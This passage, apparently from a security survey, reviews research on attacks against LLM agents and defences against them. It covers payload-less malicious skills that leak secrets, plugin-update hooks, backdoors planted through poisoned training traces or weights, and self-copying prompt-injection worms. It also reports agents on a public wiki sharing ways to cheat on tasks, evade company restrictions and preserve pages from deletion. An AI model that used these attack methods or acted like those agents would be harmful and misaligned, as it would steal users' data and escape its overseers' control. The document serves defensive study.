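A scanner that reads skills before installation caught 90.7% of Qu and colleagues' skills, largely by recognising suspicious code. Liu, Hu and colleagues therefore left the code out of the skills in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026). These skills describe the harmful step in prose, as if it were a company rule, and the agent writes the code itself.

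They combined 12 such skills with 50 harmless programming tasks. Six of the skills were designed to send the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys, to an outside server. The other six were designed to make the agent download and run a stranger's code. A leak counted as complete only if the server received the exact secrets. The table gives the success rates for each goal in percent.

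| Model | Goal | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Complete leak | 65.0 | 43.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Run outside code | 39.7 | 5.3 | 46.7 |
| GLM-5 | Complete leak | 56.7 | 37.7 | 63.0 |
| GLM-5 | Run outside code | 52.3 | 2.7 | 22.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Complete leak | 28.0 | 42.0 | 38.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Run outside code | 67.3 | 64.3 | 61.7 |

Liu and colleagues interpret this as an "alignment-security paradox", meaning that models trained more heavily to follow rules are easier to deceive with fake ones. GPT-5.4 mini did leak secrets most often on average, but in each of the three products it was less likely than MiniMax-M2.7 to run outside code. The paper also reproduces a refusal in which a model flagged the request as an attempt to trick it. The evidence for a general rule is weak because it comes from three models that rank differently on the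 two goals.

MiniMax-M2.7's lower leak rate also overstates its resistance to the attack. In almost half of its runs, it accepted the fake rule and contacted the attacker's server, but sent harmless details such as the computer's name, apparently because it misunderstood what the rule asked it to send.

Two scanners flagged none of the 12 skills, although they flagged 92% and nearly 100% of skills made with Qu and colleagues' method. The scanners check a skill's text before installation. A firewall that blocks unknown addresses could still have stopped many of the leaks, but the test environment did not have one. Both skill studies start after the user has installed the skill and the agent has loaded it, so neither measures how often that happens.

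### Hooks that arrive in an update

An attack through a hook can work without involving the model. A hook is a setting that causes the harness (the software that runs the agent loop) to run a command whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session. The harness runs the command directly, so it may never appear in the model's context.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, describe an attack that uses the gap between approval and later changes:

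1. The attacker publishes a harmless plugin, and the user installs and approves it.
2. The attacker releases an update under the same name that adds a hook.
3. The harness accepts the hook because the user has already approved the plugin.
4. When the chosen event occurs, the harness runs the attacker's command with the user's permissions.

In a demonstration on Claude Code, an update added three hooks to an approved plugin, and the harness loaded them without notifying the user or showing an approval prompt.

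They ran 40 attacks on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five model services. The attacks achieved their full effect in 770 of the 1,000 runs, with rates ranging from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on a harness called Hermes. Attacks that needed a connection to an outside controller succeeded least often, at 41.7%, because network rules often blocked them. On Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex, changing the model made almost no difference. The model can influence whether the triggering event happens, but it has no chance to refuse the command afterwards.

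The model's judgement gave partial protection in one comparison. Li and colleagues took 50 attacks from *MCPTox* and used hooks to place the malicious text in the context of Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This worked in 28 cases, compared with 46 when hooks ran the harmful command directly. In 12 of the text cases the hook never fired, so the model followed the attack in 28 of the 38 cases where the text reached it. This is some evidence that attacks written for tool descriptions in 2025 still work on a 2026 model, although here the text came through a hook rather than a tool description.

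Asking the user to approve every new hook separately would close this route. The paper reports a 0% attack success rate under that rule, but this figure follows from the design, not from test runs. Pinning the plugin to its reviewed version would also keep the new hook out while the pin stayed in place. Users might still approve a malicious hook, a possibility the study did not test. The study assumed that users had installed the plugin and accepted the update.

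### Three ways to poison an agent in training

Developers often improve an agent by fine-tuning its model, which means training it further on examples of the work it will do. For agents, these examples are traces: records of what an agent observed at each step and what it did next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, used such training to plant backdoors. If $o$ is what the agent observes and $t$ is a trigger chosen by the attacker, the trained agent should behave as

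$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o, \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{\star}$ is the normal behaviour and $\pi^{\dagger}$ the malicious one. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear.

The paper considers three places where an attacker could get in:

- Poisoned traces: the attacker supplies training data in which the trigger appears and a harmful action follows.
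- A poisoned collection environment: the developer has a strong "teacher" model generate traces by using websites and tools. The attacker controls one of these and plants an injected instruction beside the trigger. The teacher obeys, and its harmful action becomes a training example for a smaller model.
- Poisoned weights: the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.

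The experiments used two benchmarks. In τ-bench, a customer-service agent handles requests by calling tools. A privacy notice in a customer record triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a customer's personal data to an outside address. In WebArena, an agent works in a browser. Invisible text on a web page triggered the backdoor, which made the agent report the user's goal to the attacker.

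With 5% of the traces poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model took the harmful action in over 99% of triggered tasks on both benchmarks. A smaller Qwen model did so in 47% of τ-bench tasks with 5% poisoned, and exceeded 99% only when 25% of the traces were poisoned. Poisoning the collection environment worked 100% of the time on τ-bench, where it affected 5% of traces, and 91.7% of the time on WebArena, where it affected 2.3%. In the test of poisoned weights, the starting models had been trained on 50% poisoned traces. After further training on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked over 90% of the time on τ-bench and almost always on WebArena. Without the trigger, the harmful action never occurred in any test for which the paper gives a rate.

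The backdoor could also carry over to a different job. When the researchers poisoned 5% of a retail agent's training data and then tested the agent on airline tasks, the larger Qwen model took the harmful action 82% of the time and the smaller one did so 1% of the time.

Boisvert and colleagues warn that poisoned data can look beneficial because the backdoored agents complete more tasks than the original model, though most of this gain comes from fine-tuning itself. On τ-bench, the larger Qwen model completed 22.6% of tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning with 5% poisoned traces. A developer would notice the shortfall only by comparing the agent with one trained on clean data.

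All of these models have eight billion parameters or fewer, and the WebArena agents completed less than a fifth of their tasks. The experiments show that the training method can carry a backdoor into an agent's tool calls, but not how much poisoned data this would take in a frontier developer's much longer training process.

### The amount of poison and the effect of clean data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. If an attacker had to control a fixed share, larger models would require more poisoned documents because they train on more text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.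 With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

Gibberish is easy to measure but very different from a harmful payment. The test closest to an agent's behaviour fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Boisvert and colleagues' τ-bench experiment used roughly 200 poisoned traces, or 5% of about 4,000. That is close to 250, but the two attacks are too different for the similarity to mean much. If the pattern holds for agents, a developer can't rely on a large clean dataset to cancel the effect of a few hundred poisoned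 traces.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had produced for other users without the instruction. A fresh copy trained on the combined set gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't.

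They explain this with a simple regression model, which in outline treats the strength of the German habit as

$$y = w_{\text{task}}\, x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\, x_{\text{trigger}},$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together. The data therefore fix only the sum of the two weights, and training tends to assign the habit to the task. An ordinary question doesn't involve number lists, so the habit stays hidden. The clean lists have the task without the name or the habit, which pushes $w_{\text{task}}$ towards zero and leaves the name to explain the German.

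The effect also appeared with misalignment, a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating at tests, under a prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. When they mixed clean examples into the training data, the share of misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data closely, and unrelated examples weaken the effect. The models were small, and no agent took a harmful action. But a company that buys a set of traces, trains a test model on them alone and finds nothing wrong could still create a backdoor by combining them with its own similar data.

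### Access, reach and removal

The table compares the three ways into training with a poisoned tool, skill or plugin.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Agents it could reach | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, skill or plugin | Permission to publish one, or control of a publisher's account | Every agent that installs it or accepts the update | Uninstall it and undo what it changed |
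| Training traces | A role as data supplier, or control of a shared dataset | Every agent trained on the data | Find the bad traces and retrain from a clean model |
| Collection environment | Control of a website or tool that the teacher model uses | Agents trained by each developer who collects traces there | Retrain as above, and stop collecting from that source |
| Model weights | The ability to train a model and get others to use it | Every agent built on that model | Replace the model and repeat the fine-tuning |

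Poisoning the collection environment requires the least access to the developer's data, since controlling one website may be enough. But the teacher model has to visit the site and follow the planted instruction, and the developer has to keep the resulting trace. Poisoning the weights gives the attacker the most control, because the attacker trains the model. A backdoor in a popular model could spread to thousands of agents, but persuading people to build on an unknown model is harder than publishing a skill.

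Poisoned data has to be found before it can be removed from a training set. Boisvert and colleagues screened their traces with two safety filters before training. On τ-bench, neither filter flagged any of the poisoned traces. On WebArena, one flagged 7.0% of the poisoned traces and 7.7% of the clean ones, so it did no better than chance. A method that monitors the model itself caught every triggered backdoor, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks. Deleting a poisoned trace after training doesn't change the model, and further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Such training left Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors almost intact and only slowly weakened a backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted to make a model switch languages.

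Uninstalling a skill is much easier, but it doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. The nine-line script that all three models ran on Claude Code changed a setting outside the skill's folder. If a company deleted that skill, Python's package installer would keep looking for packages on the attacker's server until someone corrected the setting.

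## Experiments on spread through later tool calls and other agents

A poisoned source can affect agents that never read it, because one agent's output often becomes another's input. Since 2024, researchers have written attack texts that make an agent copy them into its own emails, files or messages, where other agents read them and do the same. False information can spread through the same channels without any instruction to copy it. The evidence for self-copying attacks comes from laboratories and simulations.

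### Three routes from one step to the next

In their *SoK* taxonomy, Yang and colleagues write a tool call as

$$\text{Invoke}(T, \theta, C) \to (o, \Delta),$$

where $T$ is the tool, $\theta$ its arguments, $C$ the credentials and other resources it can use, $o$ the output, and $\Delta$ the change it makes outside the agent. The output of one call often supplies the arguments of the next. In the invoice example, the account number from the lookup becomes an argument of the payment call.

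A compromise can also spread through a shared store. Here $\Delta$ is an entry that later runs read, such as the invoice agent's ledger note that it paid the supplier at this account. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through git repositories, where developers store and share code.

Agents also send each other messages, which the receiving agent may treat as instructions ("update this supplier's details") or as evidence ("we paid this account last month"). *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) tests systems in which some agents read outside content and another has the permissions to act. In one layout, the attacker's text enters at the first of seven agents and has to reach the seventh. Keeping the agent with those permissions off the web doesn't fully protect it, because other agents may pass it text from the web.

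Yang and colleagues give a condition for a loop between agents $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{Invoke}(A, P) \xrightarrow{\text{writes}} \Delta_{\text{env}} \;\wedge\; \text{Retrieve}(B) \ni \Delta_{\text{env}} \supseteq P .$$

Agent $A$ reads a payload $P$ and takes an action that writes $\Delta_{\text{env}}$ to the environment. Agent $B$ later retrieves what $A$ wrote, which still contains $P$. The condition requires that the payload reach $B$, but not that $B$ act on it or pass it on. Yang and colleagues have malicious instructions in mind, but a false account number also satisfies the condition.

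### When spread continues

As with a single attack, the chance that a planted text passes from one agent to the next is the product of the chances of each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. As an invented example, an agent might have a 50% chance of retrieving the text, a 40% chance of following it once retrieved, and a 50% chance of then copying it in full. The chance of all three is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so the text would pass through a chain of three such agents once in a thousand attempts on average.

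But an agent may write to many others. If each affected agent's output reaches $k$ unaffected agents, and each of those has a chance $p$ of becoming affected and passing the text on, the average number of new cases per affected agent is

$$R = k\,p .$$

With $p = 0.1$ and five contacts, $R$ is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out after reaching two agents on average, including the first. With 20 contacts, $R$ is 2, so the number of new cases doubles each round until the outbreak has reached most agents. Spread continues only if $R$ is above 1, and even then an outbreak that starts with one agent may die out by chance.

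The average number of connections can be misleading when some agents have far more than others. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) draws on epidemic models that use the whole matrix of connections. For example, suppose a central agent exchanges messages with 16 others, which have no other contacts, and each message has a 30% chance of passing on an error. The average agent has fewer than two contacts, which suggests that $R$ is about 0.6. But the central agent would affect 4.8 others on average, and each of those has a 30% chance of affecting it again after someone has corrected it. The error would return to the central agent an average of 1.44 times for each original case, so it can keep circulating.

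### Morris II and Prompt Infection

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced Morris II, named after the internet worm of 1988. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris II is only text in an email. It contains instructions for an AI email assistant to take on a new role, copy the text into its reply, and add private information from the user's other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the reply in its searchable collection of emails, and may retrieve it when writing to someone else.

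The original experiment used 50 real emails and the models GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. When the Gemini Pro assistant read 5 to 15 stored emails before each reply, it retrieved the worm for only 5% to 10% of incoming messages, but it always copied the worm and leaked data when it did. The worm would therefore spread once in every 10 to 20 emails. When the assistant read 35 to 50 stored emails, it retrieved the worm at least 65% of the time, but copied it and leaked data in at most 30% of those cases.

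In a revised version, Cohen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, with 100 emails from each. They began the worm's email with a paragraph about Enron so that searches would find it more often. With 20 stored emails as context, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts contained both the worm and private data. At that rate, the worm would reach one new assistant for every five emails, so $R$ would exceed 1 if each user sent more than five such emails to people whose assistants it had not yet reached.

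They also passed the worm along 50 chains of 20 employees, ensuring that each assistant retrieved it. The worm copied itself and leaked data over 90% of the time until the eleventh step, but only 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth. The experiment treated every draft as a sent email, but a user who read the draft would probably have noticed the worm, since its text called for a section headed "WORMY" with the attacker's instructions written out twice.

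In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested spread within a single application. One agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the attack, and passed its work to others with roles such as summariser and editor. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when all agents shared the full history. With only partial history, attacks without a copying instruction rarely got past the second agent. With a shared history, copying mattered less because later agents could see the earlier messages, and for data theft in longer pipelines, the version without copying did slightly better.

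They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The attack reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. It spread quickly at first and slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

This result depended on getting agents to recall the attack text. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The attack text told the rating model to give it the top score of 10, and GPT-4o did so every time. Without that instruction, the text's average rating was 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns because agents stopped recalling it.

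### Self-copying text in newer agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, the personal agent discussed earlier. An OpenClaw agent loads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. The attack has three steps:

1. In a shared chat, an infected agent persuades another to add the attacker's text to this file.
2. When the second agent restarts, it reads the file and runs the attacker's command.
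3. The file also tells the agent to pass the text on whenever it replies or acts in a shared chat.

A trial succeeded only if all three steps worked. Across five models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. In separate tests, the researchers let infections run for up to five steps, using MiniMax-M2.5 by default. The table compares three ways of passing on the attack.

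| What the infected agent shares | Success in single trials, all models (%) | Success per step in a chain (%) | Average chain length (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51 | 86 | 4.1 |
| A recommendation for a malicious skill | 82 | 96 | 4.8 |
| The attack text itself, in a chat message | 55 | 74 | 3.0 |

Links and skills lead every victim to the same file, so the text stays the same as it spreads. Chat messages pass through a model each time they are relayed, and their wording gradually weakens. For example, a "coordinator directive" could become a "peer suggestion".

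An agent can spread the attack without doing any other harm. Kimi-K2.5 saved the text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the attacker's command in only 48%. A company that looks only for harmful commands could therefore miss some agents that are spreading the attack.

Zhang and colleagues then estimated what might happen among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle, which gives 4.2 new infections per cycle with MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 with Kimi-K2.5. If owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents each cycle, at least 95% of agents would eventually be infected, whichever of the five models they ran. Cleaning up half of the infected agents each cycle would reduce that share to between 37% and 58%.

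These projections assume five contacts, a number the experiment did not measure. The success rates also allow up to three attempts on each victim, with up to eight exchanges per attempt. MiniMax-M2.5's rate was 62% on the first attempt, compared with 84% when retries are included. However, the calculation counts only infections in which the attacker's command also ran, and an infection can spread without that. With one contact per cycle and half of infected agents cleaned up, the outbreak dies out in the model.

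In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), an attack spread between different agent frameworks in three steps without being adapted to each one. Because agents often summarise what they read, the researchers used one model to write attack texts, another to summarise them as an agent would, and a third to judge whether the attack survived. They withheld detailed success rates and the frameworks' names while developers worked on fixes, so the study shows that this spread is possible, but not how likely it is.

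*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed similar attacks in September 2026. In the company's simulations, agents had copied malicious instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tool calls. These attacks differ from the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which uses a language model to work out how to break into each new computer.

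### How false facts spread

Unlike a self-copying attack, which needs each agent to follow an unusual instruction, a false fact can spread through ordinary work. For example, once the thief's account number is in the ledger, another agent may include it in a supplier report. Summarising tends to weaken an attacker's instructions, but a good summary of a payment would keep the account number.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies three causes of such cascades: agents use each other's output as a premise, repetition makes a claim seem better supported, and agents store unverified claims and reuse them. The ledger and the supplier report could look like two confirmations of the account number even though both came from the same poisoned record.

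Researchers studying this kind of spread need to distinguish accepting a claim from mentioning it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim only if it commits to the claim or reasons from it, so an agent that repeats the account number to question it hasn't adopted it. A group reaches "false consensus" when adoption stays above a set threshold for several rounds in a row.

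False facts also can't spread as widely as a worm. A worm can attach itself to any message, but the supplier's account number is relevant only to agents that deal with that supplier. A false number may therefore affect few agents but keep causing losses with every payment.

### Hubs, chains and majority votes

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) compares networks using a model of how opinions change. In a star network, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't talk to each other. If $b_i$ is an outer agent's belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, and $b_c$ is the central agent's, then

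$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma\, s_i + (1-\gamma)\big[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\, b_c(t)\big].$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's original belief, $\gamma$ is how firmly it holds to that belief, and $\alpha$ is how much weight it gives its current view compared with the central agent's. The central agent follows a similar rule, using a weighted average of the outer agents' beliefs.

The position of the compromised agent can matter a great deal. For illustration, take five agents with equal influence, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, where one agent always insists on a false claim and the others initially reject it. If the compromised agent is at the centre of a star, the others' belief in the claim settles at about 0.67. If it is an outer agent, the centre settles at 0.25 and the other outer agents at about 0.17. If all five agents talk to each other, the honest ones settle at about 0.29. In this model,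 a star is the riskiest arrangement if its centre is compromised, but it is safer than full connection if an outer agent is compromised.

*Corrupting Ties* (2026) tests biased input in groups of five agents connected in five different ways. Fully connected groups and partly connected "mesh" groups decide by majority vote, while stars, chains and cycles leave the decision to one agent. One compromised agent has to win over at least two others to carry a vote, but a compromised final agent in a chain can decide the outcome alone. Comparisons between the arrangements therefore reflect both who talks to whom and who decides.

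*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility* notes that, in comparisons between networks, more connections also mean more messages unless researchers fix the total number. If a fully connected group spreads more errors than a chain, part of the reason may be that its agents read more messages.

### Mixed models, permissions and human review

Most of these experiments use the same model for every agent in a run. *Corrupting Ties* does so deliberately, to isolate the effect of the connections between agents. A company that uses several models might be safer, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. But the attack might still spread. In *AgentWorm*'s projection for MiniMax-M2.5, replacing half the agents with ones that never accept the attack would halve new infections per cycle from 4.2 to 2.1, which is still above 1, the level above which an attack keeps growing.

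The tests also provide little evidence of how permissions would limit spread in practice. Cohen and colleagues' assistants wrote drafts, and the agents in Lee and Tiwari's towns only talked. *AgentWorm*'s main trials used real OpenClaw software, but with default settings that let agents edit their own instruction files and run commands without approval. An invoice agent that could write only to fixed ledger fields would have fewer ways to pass on a worm, but it could still pass on a false account number.

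The experiments largely leave out human review. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people in a real chat might notice one agent asking another to change its settings, and that other messages would compete for the agent's attention. They expect slower spread and lower success rates in real use.

Research on slow attacks across many agents is still scarce. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Chu did the classification alone, so the exact counts are uncertain.

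### Spread outside the laboratory

No source discussed here documents an attacker's text copying itself between agents in public use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says Morris II shows that such a worm is feasible, not that one has been seen on public email systems. *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, by the security writer Miessler, still described one as a future possibility in August 2026. Worms have spread through software packages, as in the TanStack attack, but they run as ordinary code and don't need an agent to follow their instructions.

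Agents have, however, left messages for each other on a public website. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), relayed a Reuters investigation into a German-language programmers' wiki where two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The report attributes the activity to OpenAI's agents. The agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. When the site's administrators began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent directed others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

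In this real example, a shared store carried instructions between agents, but no outside attacker had planted them. The account doesn't establish how often an agent changed its behaviour after reading another's message, so it can't be used to estimate $R$.

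## Tests of defences: hardened models, detectors, permission limits and human approval

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences for agents, most of them designed to keep harmful content away from the model or detect it on arrival. Some stop nearly all injected instructions in recent tests, but they do little when the harmful content is a plausible fact in a trusted record. The controls that would protect the invoice company are mostly ordinary payment rules, and they work only if they use information the thief could not change.

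### A count of 452 safeguards

Truong-Le and colleagues, whose review dates from November 2026 and covers work up to July, sorted 452 safeguards by purpose.

| Type | Purpose | Safeguards | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Keep harmful content or tools out | 247 | 54.6 |
| Detective | Spot them | 141 | 31.2 |
| Containment | Limit the damage | 48 | 10.6 |
| Corrective | Remove or repair what the attacker changed | 14 | 3.1 |
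| Recovery | Support the response afterwards | 2 | 0.4 |

Only 16 safeguards deal with the aftermath of an attack. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 of the 278 tested attack-safeguard pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Tests therefore showed strong protection for about 5% of all 660 pairs.

These numbers describe what researchers have published, not how well defences work in use. A spending limit may stop many attacks without any paper reporting it. "Strong" means the attack rarely succeeded under the test's own assumptions, which may have included a weak attacker. A single paper can also contribute many pairs, which the review warns against treating as independent observations.

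The coding is uncertain too. Two people read the sources separately, and one recorded 412 safeguards while the other recorded 218, with 172 in common. On the shared ones, they agreed about the type in 69% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here $\kappa$ is 0.41, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 48%. They agreed on which part of the system a safeguard acts on in only 41% of cases. The team settled disagreements by going back to the sources, but another team would probably get different totals. The review gives no agreement figure for the strong, partial and limited ratings, so the 32 is a rough number.

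### Models trained to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give instructions different weight depending on where they come from, an approach OpenAI researchers described in 2024 as an instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything in a web page or a tool's output. The training examples include lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher ones, which the model learns to ignore. They also include harmless lower-ranked instructions, which it learns to follow, because a model that ignored every instruction in a document would be useless for many tasks. OpenAI still calls resistance to planted instructions a hard, open problem.

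Newer training uses an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns by attacking other models in simulated tasks, where it may control part of a file, an email or a tool's output. GPT-Red gets a reward when an attack works, and the defending models get one when they resist and still finish the user's task, which discourages them from refusing everything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

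Developers now publish how often their models fail to resist injected instructions. The table includes results from Anthropic's system cards (safety reports issued with new models), as reported by Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last row is from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

| Model | Test | Attack success (%) | Source |
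|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09 | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41 | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0 | The Decoder |
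| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87 | Cross |

The table shows improvement within each test, but it can't be used to rank the companies because the attackers and scenarios differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

The evidence on Google's models comes from PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, shorter and simpler tests may be missing weaknesses that appear in real work.

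Software around the model provides part of the protection. In Anthropic's tests of browser use, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The company's older safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and its improved ones to 1.4%.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 resists instructions in web pages and tools better than before, but is more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their messages. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the issues that developers should handle. A likely explanation is that the model is trained to rank user messages above web pages, so pasted text gets the trust given to the user even when a stranger wrote it.

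None of this would stop the invoice payment. The sample attacks for GPT-Red include fraudulent payment instructions (The Hacker News, 2026), so a model trained on them might well refuse an email telling it to pay a new account. But the poisoned supplier record contains no instruction, so the model has no conflict to resolve.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program that inspects the agent's inputs or actions and raises an alarm. A perplexity filter, one simple kind, flags text that a language model finds improbable, such as the odd strings that some attacks use as triggers. Truong-Le and colleagues rated this filter's protection against *AgentPoison* as limited. They gave the same rating to the protection that a filter based on Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, offers against poisoned tool descriptions. A malicious tool description can be written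 in fluent, businesslike sentences that look neither improbable nor unsafe.

Other detectors watch what the agent does. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies one pattern in agent logs, a memory lookup followed by an email. If an attacker has planted an email address in the agent's memory, the agent must look the address up before sending anything to it. In the control tests, where the agent could get the address only through a logged lookup, all 289 successful attacks showed this pattern.

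Given one successful attack and one failed attack, a classifier built on such patterns ranked the successful one higher 99% of the time, but every session in that comparison contained poisoned data. When Leong ran harmless sessions on 13 models, the pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of them, because agents also look up addresses for legitimate emails. Models that never obeyed the attacker could show the pattern in every run.

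False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of sessions that are attacks, $s$ the share of attacks that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 1% of sessions are attacks, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 24.7% of harmless sessions, about 4% of its alarms are real, or roughly 24 false alarms for every real one. Leong puts the share of real alarms at 3.85% at most.

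Leong tested a check on the email's recipient, but it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the company. Requiring both an outside recipient and the detector's original pattern still flagged 45% of them. Leong therefore withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter. The pattern also does not appear in the log if the agent's software adds memories to the context automatically, without a tool call.

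Neither kind of detector would help the invoice company, because the text is a normal account number and the log contains the usual lookup followed by a payment. A more useful alarm would compare each account number with the one used for the supplier's previous payment. With the invented figures from earlier, this rule would raise about eight false alarms a month among 1,000 payments. It would need a separate copy of past payments, and it would miss a thief who edited the record before the supplier's first payment.

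### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Many defences got good results against a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study a defence, try an attack, see what happens and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences this way, including special prompts, extra training, filters and hidden checks. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

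The researchers used several methods that repeat the same loop: propose an attack, run it against the defended model, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In a separate contest, over 500 people tried to break the same defences by hand, and together they defeated every one.

These attackers had advantages that outsiders often lack, including many attempts and detailed feedback. Someone who sends a company one malicious email may never learn how its agent responded. But attackers can sometimes practise elsewhere. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, then used them on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another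 customer's order.

Test results also depend heavily on the attacker. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a test where human attackers succeeded in 13%. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, while several fixed tests had become too easy to reveal differences between OpenAI's latest models.

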